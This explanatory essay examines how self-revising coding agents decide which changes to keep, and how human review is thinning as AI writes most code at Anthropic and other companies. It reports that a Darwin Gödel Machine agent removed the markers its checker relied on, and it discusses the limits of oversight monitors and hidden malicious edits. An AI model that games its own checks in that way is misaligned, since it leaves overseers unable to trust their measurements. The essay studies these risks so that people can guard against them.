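The experiment does not test the full guarantee. Its target allowed an average change of 50 points on tasks the agent already solved. By the inequality above, a candidate that barely meets this target is certain to be an improvement only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

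### One hundred useless changes

A test at the 5% level accepts a useless change at most 5% of the time. That is reassuring for a single change, but a self-revising agent may test hundreds. If 100 useless changes each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

and on average five will pass. Testing each change at the 0.05% level keeps the chance of any false acceptance below 5%, since 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05.

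The stricter level requires more data. If each version attempts its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks per version needed to detect a rise of $d$ from a score near 50% is about

$$n \approx \frac{0.5\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

$z_\alpha$ is 1.64 for a one-sided test at the 5% level and 3.29 at the 0.05% level. For an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% therefore takes about 1,240 tasks per version at the 5% level and about 3,400 at the 0.05% level.

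SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $350 for 60 tasks, running 100 candidates on 3,400 tasks each would cost about $2 million. Testing both versions on the same tasks greatly reduces the number needed. If only the candidate solves 10% of the tasks and only the old version solves another 5%, about 1,000 tasks are enough even at the stricter level. Still, few developers would pay for that many attempts to check a five-point gain.

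### A single error budget

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), which Wu and colleagues first released in October 2025 and have since revised, divides one error budget among all the tests in a run. With a budget of 5%, test number $k$ can use the level

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. However many tests follow, the levels never add up to more than 5%. The chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the agent is at most the sum of the levels, even if the tests depend on one another.

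Before each test, the system freezes the candidate and the scoring rule and records how much of the budget the test will use. It then compares the candidate with the current version on newly drawn tasks. Failed and interrupted tests also use up budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The record therefore includes rejected candidates.

The evaluator, the test data, the code for the test and the budget records must be in protected files. Otherwise, the agent could pass by changing the measurement, as a Darwin Gödel Machine agent did when it removed the markers its checker relied on.

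SGM can use a test that works like a series of bets. A score starts at 1. In one version, the system multiplies it by 1.2 whenever only the candidate solves a task and by 0.8 whenever only the current version does. If the candidate is no better, the score does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The system can therefore check the score along the way and stop early. A candidate that never loses a comparison needs 17 wins to pass at the 5% level. For the tenth test in the run, the score must reach 2,200, which takes 43 wins without a loss.

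Real improvements become hard to confirm. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a candidate that wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%, with at most 512 comparisons. The chance is 28.7% at the 5% level and only 4.6% at the level of the tenth test. The bet size is part of the reason, but no test at that level could raise the chance above 14.6% with the same amount of data.

They also simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in which a program adjusted its settings for numerical integration. When the program kept any setting that looked better on eight sampled problems, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that did not help. With SGM, no runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but SGM used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change at the 5% significance level, with no overall error budget, also produced no false acceptances and did slightly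 better with fewer evaluations.

In a second set of simulations, the budget did reduce false acceptances, from between 3% and 4% of runs to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented involved changes with no effect rather than harmful changes, and the final results were worse because SGM also rejected more of the useful changes. This is a poor trade if only performance matters, but it may be a better one for an auditor, who also has to read the accepted changes that have no effect.

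None of these experiments involved an agent that edits its own harness. In the most realistic one, SGM accepted a retrained image classifier that was 11.9 points better and rejected the next version, which had gained 0.4 points in development but nothing in the confirmation test.

SGM does not guarantee progress or limit how large a rare loss can be. Wu and colleagues also show that if the levels have a finite sum and each test can supply only limited evidence, the expected number of accepted changes is finite even in an endless run. Such an agent eventually stops changing, which would be more useful to an auditor than to a developer.

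### Limiting the share of bad changes

A requirement to avoid accepting even one bad change may be too strict for an agent that revises itself for months. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of bad changes among those the agent accepts. With a limit of 10% and 40 accepted changes, about four could be bad.

TRUST becomes less strict as the agent accepts more changes. Suppose the limit is 10% and the budget is split equally across ten rounds. The first test runs at the 1% level. If the agent has already accepted four changes, the next test runs at 5%, because one more mistake would be a smaller share of all accepted changes. A language model can adjust each round's share after reading the proposed change and earlier results, but it can't exceed the remaining budget.

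TRUST also allows the system to reuse validation tasks. Earlier results on these tasks influence how the agent writes later candidates, so those candidates tend to look better than they are. To correct for this, the test requires more evidence from reused tasks. The guarantee assumes that this correction is large enough, which a developer can't easily check.

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with a rule that keeps any change with a higher validation score, using three benchmarks and two models. TRUST reduced the share of accepted changes that failed to improve the agent from 45.6% to 2.8%, and the average largest drop from an earlier peak from 5 points to 0.05. Its final gain averaged 24.8 points, more than that of the other statistical rules they tested, including one based on SGM.

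The guarantee applies only to losses above a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is one point, 20 changes that each lower the score by 0.9 points would lower it by 18 points in total, and none would count as bad. Statisticians who study updates to medical software call this gradual decline bio-creep.

The tolerance has an advantage for readability, however, because it lets the system accept an edit that only tidies the code.

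| Rule | What it limits | Validation tasks | A clean-up that leaves the score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Gate | The chance of accepting a change without the promised gain | New reference data after each accepted change | Should fail |
| SGM | The chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help | New draws for every test | Counts as an error if accepted |
| TRUST | The share of accepted changes with an unacceptable loss | Reuse with a correction | Can pass |

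Under the first two rules, an agent can add 400 lines for a confirmed gain but will rarely be allowed to delete 400 lines that do nothing. These rules protect performance and block many useless additions, but they make the ones that get through harder to remove. A designer could require proof of a gain for edits that add code and only evidence of no serious loss for edits that remove it. To prevent gradual decline, the system would then have to compare the agent occasionally with an older version as well as the latest one.

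### Limits on what the agent can become

Testing every change may not be enough if the set of possible agents keeps growing. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) ask when an agent that modifies itself can still learn reliably from limited data. Their answer depends on capacity, which they measure by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of programs can label in every possible way.

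For example, suppose a program labels a number "yes" if a polynomial is positive there and "no" otherwise. A straight line can produce any labels for two numbers, and a polynomial of degree 19 can do so for any 20. If an agent may raise the degree whenever that improves the fit, it can match 20 random labels perfectly without learning anything that helps it predict the twenty-first.

Reliable learning is possible, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the family of all programs that the agent could reach by following its own rules for accepting changes has finite VC dimension.

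The proof has two directions. If the dimension is at most $K$, then with probability at least $1 - p$, the error rate of every program in the family on $m$ examples differs from its true error rate by no more than about

$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/p)}{m}}$$

If a family of programs has finite VC dimension, then with enough examples, the program that does best on the sample is close to the best in the family. If the dimension is infinite, then for any sample size there is a much larger set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Knowing the labels in the sample doesn't help predict the labels in the rest of that set, so no fixed amount of data is enough.

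Wang, Dorchen and Jin turn this into an acceptance rule with two requirements. A change must improve the validation result by a set margin, and the new program must belong to a family whose capacity is capped in advance. The same validation data can then be reused for any number of changes, because the bound covers the whole family at once. The rule also limits how many changes the agent can accept. If its error rate starts at 30%, the lowest in the family is 10%, and each change must bring a true improvement of at least one percentage point, the limit is 20 changes.

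Capacity is different from lines of code. A fixed program of 100,000 lines with nothing left to adjust is a single function and has no capacity in this sense, however hard it is to read. A one-line rule that checks whether $\sin(ax)$ is positive has infinite capacity if $a$ can be any number. A limit on characters caps capacity, because $n$ bits of text can describe at most $2^n$ programs, and a set of that many programs has a VC dimension of at most $n$. But 100,000 lines of 40 characters are about 32 million bits, far too many for the bound to be useful with a few hundred tasks.

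The capacity condition therefore protects performance by keeping test results informative, but it does not improve readability. It is also hard to apply because, as Wang, Dorchen and Jin note, a computable estimate of capacity may be loose or become invalid when an agent combines several kinds of change. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for any data, and modern neural networks often learn well without them. An agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but does not necessarily perform worse.

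The agent must also be unable to loosen the cap, so either the acceptance rule must be in protected files or any change to it must preserve the cap. *Position: Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* goes further and suggests that an agent that modifies itself to raise its score may become unable to learn from correction.

### A frozen model and a changing harness

Most of the agents described so far keep their foundation model fixed, but *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that this does not make them predictable. The argument starts from the fact that a bounded score limits total improvement. If quality can't exceed 1 and the agent starts at 0.6, its future gains can't total more than 0.4. At most eight rounds can then gain 0.05 or more, so the gains must eventually shrink.

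According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, a frozen model sets the final limit on an agent's performance, but the harness affects how the agent approaches that limit. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation and use it in every later round. With the same model, it could then check fixes that it couldn't check before. Such a tool could lead to a sudden improvement after a long period of small gains. They assume, but do not prove, that rewriting the harness can expand what the agent can do in this way. Qwen Code's quality changed across 35 releases with a fixed model, which at least shows that the harness matters.

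They object that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so changes to the harness between assessments go unexamined. They want audits to track changes to the harness as well as the model. To tell which harness produced a given result, an auditor needs a list of the agent's tools, tests, prompts and workflows, each with a version number. This list does not by itself protect performance or readability.

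The paper's data show that revisions tend to shrink, but not why. In 401 real development sessions with AI agents, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one commit to the next. The same happened in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so the pattern can't be evidence of a limit specific to agents. In a separate experiment, agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 bugs from SWE-bench Lite. The gains from extra rounds shrank towards zero, but the bugs left for later rounds were also harder.

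In both cases, the agents were revising code for a task, not their own harness. The bug experiment is more informative about review panels. Six agent configurations from one model family each attempted every bug in five independent runs. For 23 of the 55 bugs, most of the 30 attempts failed, and for at least one bug, all 30 failed. Reviewers from a single model family may well miss the same problems too.

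Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to test their hypothesis, but they did not run it. Researchers would keep the model fixed, add harness capabilities one at a time, and measure the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If a new tool makes previously unsolvable tasks solvable, the harness has expanded what the agent can do. If the agent only solves the same tasks sooner, the tool has made its search more efficient.

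### Choosing changes without a benchmark

The Gödel machine evaluates a rewrite by its expected utility, and the statistical rules evaluate it by its results on tasks. In November 2026, a group that includes Schmidhuber published a method in which the agent instead decides what to keep by inspecting code (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*). No candidate attempts a benchmark task during the process.

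In each generation of the ELITE method, the agent looks for limitations in its own source code and proposes several improvements. It implements each one separately, starting from the same parent. Automatic checks then remove candidates that don't compile, lack a required interface or change files outside the permitted area.

The model next compares the remaining versions. It looks for mechanisms that work well together, do the same job, conflict with each other, are needlessly complex or are unfinished. It then adds a compatible set of these mechanisms to the parent as a single change. If the result passes stricter checks, including a short trial of the main program, it becomes the next agent; otherwise, the parent stays.

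On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's method reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's reached 88.3%, but with so few tasks, these differences could be chance. ELITE took about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine's method and a third as long as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's. It never used task results to choose changes, so it had no opportunity to select shortcuts for particular benchmark tasks.

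Inspecting the code can reveal redundancy that a score cannot. Suppose one candidate adds a retry limit inside the command tool and another adds one in the main loop. Both might raise the score, and a system that accepts them one after the other could end up with two limits that interact badly. A model that compares the code can detect that they do the same job and keep only one. Of the acceptance methods considered here, only ELITE checks for redundancy and needless complexity before a change becomes permanent, so it directly targets some causes of bloat.

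It doesn't guarantee readability. The model that wrote the code also decides what counts as too complex, and a high score doesn't show that its judgement kept the program small. The checks also provide no statistical protection for performance, since they establish only that the agent runs. Performance collapsed when Ren, Rong and colleagues removed the automatic filter, so the checks are still essential.

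## Claude at Anthropic: human review of code written by AI

In most of the systems described so far, an agent or a fixed rule decides which edits to keep. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a much larger case in which engineers still direct the work and approve the results. Claude writes most of the company's new code, including software used to develop and run Claude. How well anyone understands that code therefore depends on how carefully the engineers read it.

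### Anthropic's own figures

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that the company merged into its production code in May. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% counts only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and the rest includes automatically generated code, so people wrote only part of the rest. All of Anthropic's figures here are self-reported.

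The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which is slightly different because output had already started to rise in 2025. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

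If both numbers are roughly right, each unit of output now takes about twice as much code. The extra code could be bloat, but it could also be tests or small tools that nobody would have built before. The two figures cover different groups and months, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In a personal analysis for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Kwa (2026) calculated that an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that today's lines are as good and as concise as those from before 2025. If Claude uses more lines for the same job, the gain in output is smaller, but a reviewer still has to read every line.

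### What people decide

yoyo chooses its own tasks and keeps a change if the tests pass. At Anthropic, an engineer sets the goal, Claude often chooses the method, and the engineer reviews the result. The consequences can reach further than in the other cases, since a fault in the software for training Claude could affect the next model's weights as well as its harness.

Anthropic published newer figures in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a high-level request under a person's supervision. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the definition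 requires a person to approve the result but not to understand it.

Anthropic may be loosening its review practice. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described several steps of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third. According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary of his post, development at this step is automated, software reviews the changes, and people manage only the exceptions. On the fourth step, which Cherny said Anthropic was pushing towards, Claude starts most of the agents itself. His description is hard to reconcile with the June account, in which engineers direct and review Claude's work, although practice may differ between teams.

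People also see very little of what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checked every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so they are unlikely to stop an edit that only makes a function unreadable.

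### Code quality and the automated reviewer

Anthropic considers code good if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. The company has measurements for the first criterion. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, although a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded.

The only evidence Anthropic offers on the second criterion, which matters more for auditability, is the opinions of its staff. They don't fully agree, but many think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Measurements of complexity and duplication would be more convincing. On SlopCodeBench, later Claude models still concentrated more of a program's complexity in large functions than human-written repositories do.

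An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat site. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer can catch bugs that people miss. But the test does not show how many bugs people catch and Claude misses, or how often Claude raises a false alarm. The company's engineers seem to have written much of the code in the test. Claude may do worse on its own code, because a model that reviews its own work can share the author's blind spots, as the developers of Ouroboros acknowledge.

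In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic explains that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. Anyone reviewing the fixes has the same difficulty. At 15 minutes per fix, the review would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. Anthropic does not report how closely anyone read the fixes.

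### The size of Claude Code

Claude does much of this work in the Claude Code harness, so the harness's code is Anthropic's closest equivalent to a self-revising agent's code. Anthropic has not published what share of the changes to that code people check line by line. But on 31 March 2026, a security researcher found that version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file from which anyone could recover the original code.

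Published line counts for the leaked Claude Code source differ by a factor of about three. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) and *Inside Claude Code* both give about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, while *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) gives about 163,000 lines for the same version. The difference may come from comments, generated code or outside libraries. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed it on human error in packaging, but did not confirm either count.

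The average file has about 270 lines by the larger count, which is manageable, but a few files could still be enormous, and growth can't be measured from a single version. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need between about 820 and 2,560 hours to read the program once, so nobody could read all of it before each release.

### What happened to review at another company

Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, but it has published little data on this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

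Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. He et al. attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate is that adopting and using it raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

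The number of pull requests at Anthropic rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the company relied increasingly on software for review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
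| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were 310 by the end. If the shares and the totals start from the same period, the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

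The usual warning signs changed little. The share of pull requests that were merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

The simplest explanation is that the code was sound. If careless review had let through many more serious faults, some should have led to reverts, and He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Reviewers who read less may notice fewer faults.

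Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, of which 30 are faulty, and its engineers notice and revert 20. The revert rate is 2%. Later it merges 3,100 changes a month, of which 155 are faulty, and the engineers notice and revert 62. The rate is still 2%, but the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 10 to 93.

Engineers may also have repaired faulty changes instead of undoing them. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones, but in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

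A correct change can still make a program harder to audit, and neither reverts nor bug fixes would reveal it. He et al. note that their measures don't capture maintainability. The company also had many new repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so output and the resulting load on reviewers may grow more slowly elsewhere.

Data from open-source projects also suggest that reviewers are giving each line less attention. Bodkin and colleagues analysed pull requests from 2,135 repositories and found that, between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per 1,000 changed lines fell by 64% for pull requests with traces of AI use and by 54% for the rest. People still formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use, but they left fewer comments per line.

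*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some without commenting. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from people. Both can be true, because a larger pull request can attract more comments in total but fewer per line. In the first dataset, agents wrote 72% of the review comments.

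### A review budget

The earlier estimate of nearly five hours a day to read yoyo's 930 net new lines is based on a speed of 200 lines an hour. Reading speed varies with the code and the reader, but even at 400 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 2.3 hours a day.

One agent would therefore take up between a quarter and more than half of a person's eight-hour day. Net growth also leaves out rewritten code. If the agent adds 1,500 lines and deletes 570, net growth is still 930, but the reviewer has 1,500 new lines to read, which takes 3.8 to 7.5 hours. The reviewer should also check that none of the deleted lines did anything important.

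Anthropic says the number of lines its engineers merge has risen eightfold, but it does not give the number itself. Suppose each engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and reviewed one colleague's code. The review would have taken 15 to 30 minutes a day. Reviewing 800 lines would take two to four hours, and the engineer would still have to direct Claude.

This makes review an obvious place to save time. Suppose writing a change used to take 80% of the work and reviewing it 20%. If Claude makes the writing eight times faster, the whole job takes 30% of the original time, and review accounts for two-thirds of that. Doubling the writing speed again would save another 5% of the original time, but halving the review would save 10%.

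### Rubber stamps, and what companies can do about them

A reviewer who must approve far more code than they can read ends up approving changes without scrutinizing them. The log still records each approval, so the lineage looks complete, but the approval is not evidence that anyone understood the change. Bodkin and colleagues consider approval without understanding meaningless.

Reviewers may also lose the ability to judge the code. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

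One reply is that people need to review only risky code, such as permissions, payments or the acceptance rule itself. If a fifth of yoyo's 930 lines fell into this category, reading them would take 28 to 56 minutes a day. I think this is the most practical of the proposals, but it depends on sorting the changes correctly. A one-line edit to an ordinary settings file can disable a safeguard, and if a model does the sorting, people may never see its mistakes. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking the code that people no longer read.

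Automated checks such as tests, linters and complexity limits can take over much of the routine review, and they apply consistently to every change. But they detect only the problems that somebody thought to specify, and if the AI also writes the tests, it may make the same wrong assumption in both the code and the tests.

Smaller changes are easier to understand one at a time, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 at the company He and colleagues studied. Even small changes don't guarantee understanding, as the earlier example of fifty four-line edits to one function showed.

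Only AI reviewers can easily keep pace with AI authors. Anthropic's retrospective test suggests that they are well worth using, but even with them, there may be no person who understands the resulting code.

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test this directly with comprehension audits. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and, at short notice, ask the team responsible to explain its design, its behaviour and how it fails. The team could use AI to find and display the code but not to answer. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the field lacks that knowledge. If the team failed, any release that depends on the work would have to wait until they had filled the gap in their understanding.

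The number of audits needed depends on how rare the problem is and hardly on how much code there is. If a quarter of the projects have nobody who adequately understands them, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project, since $1 - 0.75^{17} \approx 0.99$. If the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of at least 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's.

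Audits of this kind can show that a company has a problem, but not which unaudited projects have it. They are also untested, and auditors who depend on a company for access or income may hesitate to fail it. Still, people have a good reason to read a change promptly if they may have to explain it a week later.

### What laboratories do not report

Outsiders can't yet tell how far this problem extends at the leading AI laboratories. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find no systematic reporting on how much of AI development is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. They note that several laboratories say AI writes most of their new code, and that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda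 or designs its successor.

Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. This figure is an attempt to measure automation, but it can be compared with other companies' figures only if they use the same method. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

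Sarma and colleagues also treat AI research agents as a security problem, because the agents have insider access to a laboratory's code, data and models. An attacker who took control of an agent could subtly influence later AI systems. Malicious edits would be easiest to hide in code that people approve without reading.

An auditor would also want more basic figures, such as the share of merged changes that a person reads in full, the time reviewers spend on each, and the size and complexity of the code over time. Bodkin and colleagues found no leading laboratory that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand AI-written work. The closest measure is how often people step in to correct an agent, but an engineer may step in because a test failed, without having read the code.

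Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Those evaluators could pick merged changes at random and ask whoever approved them to explain what the code does.
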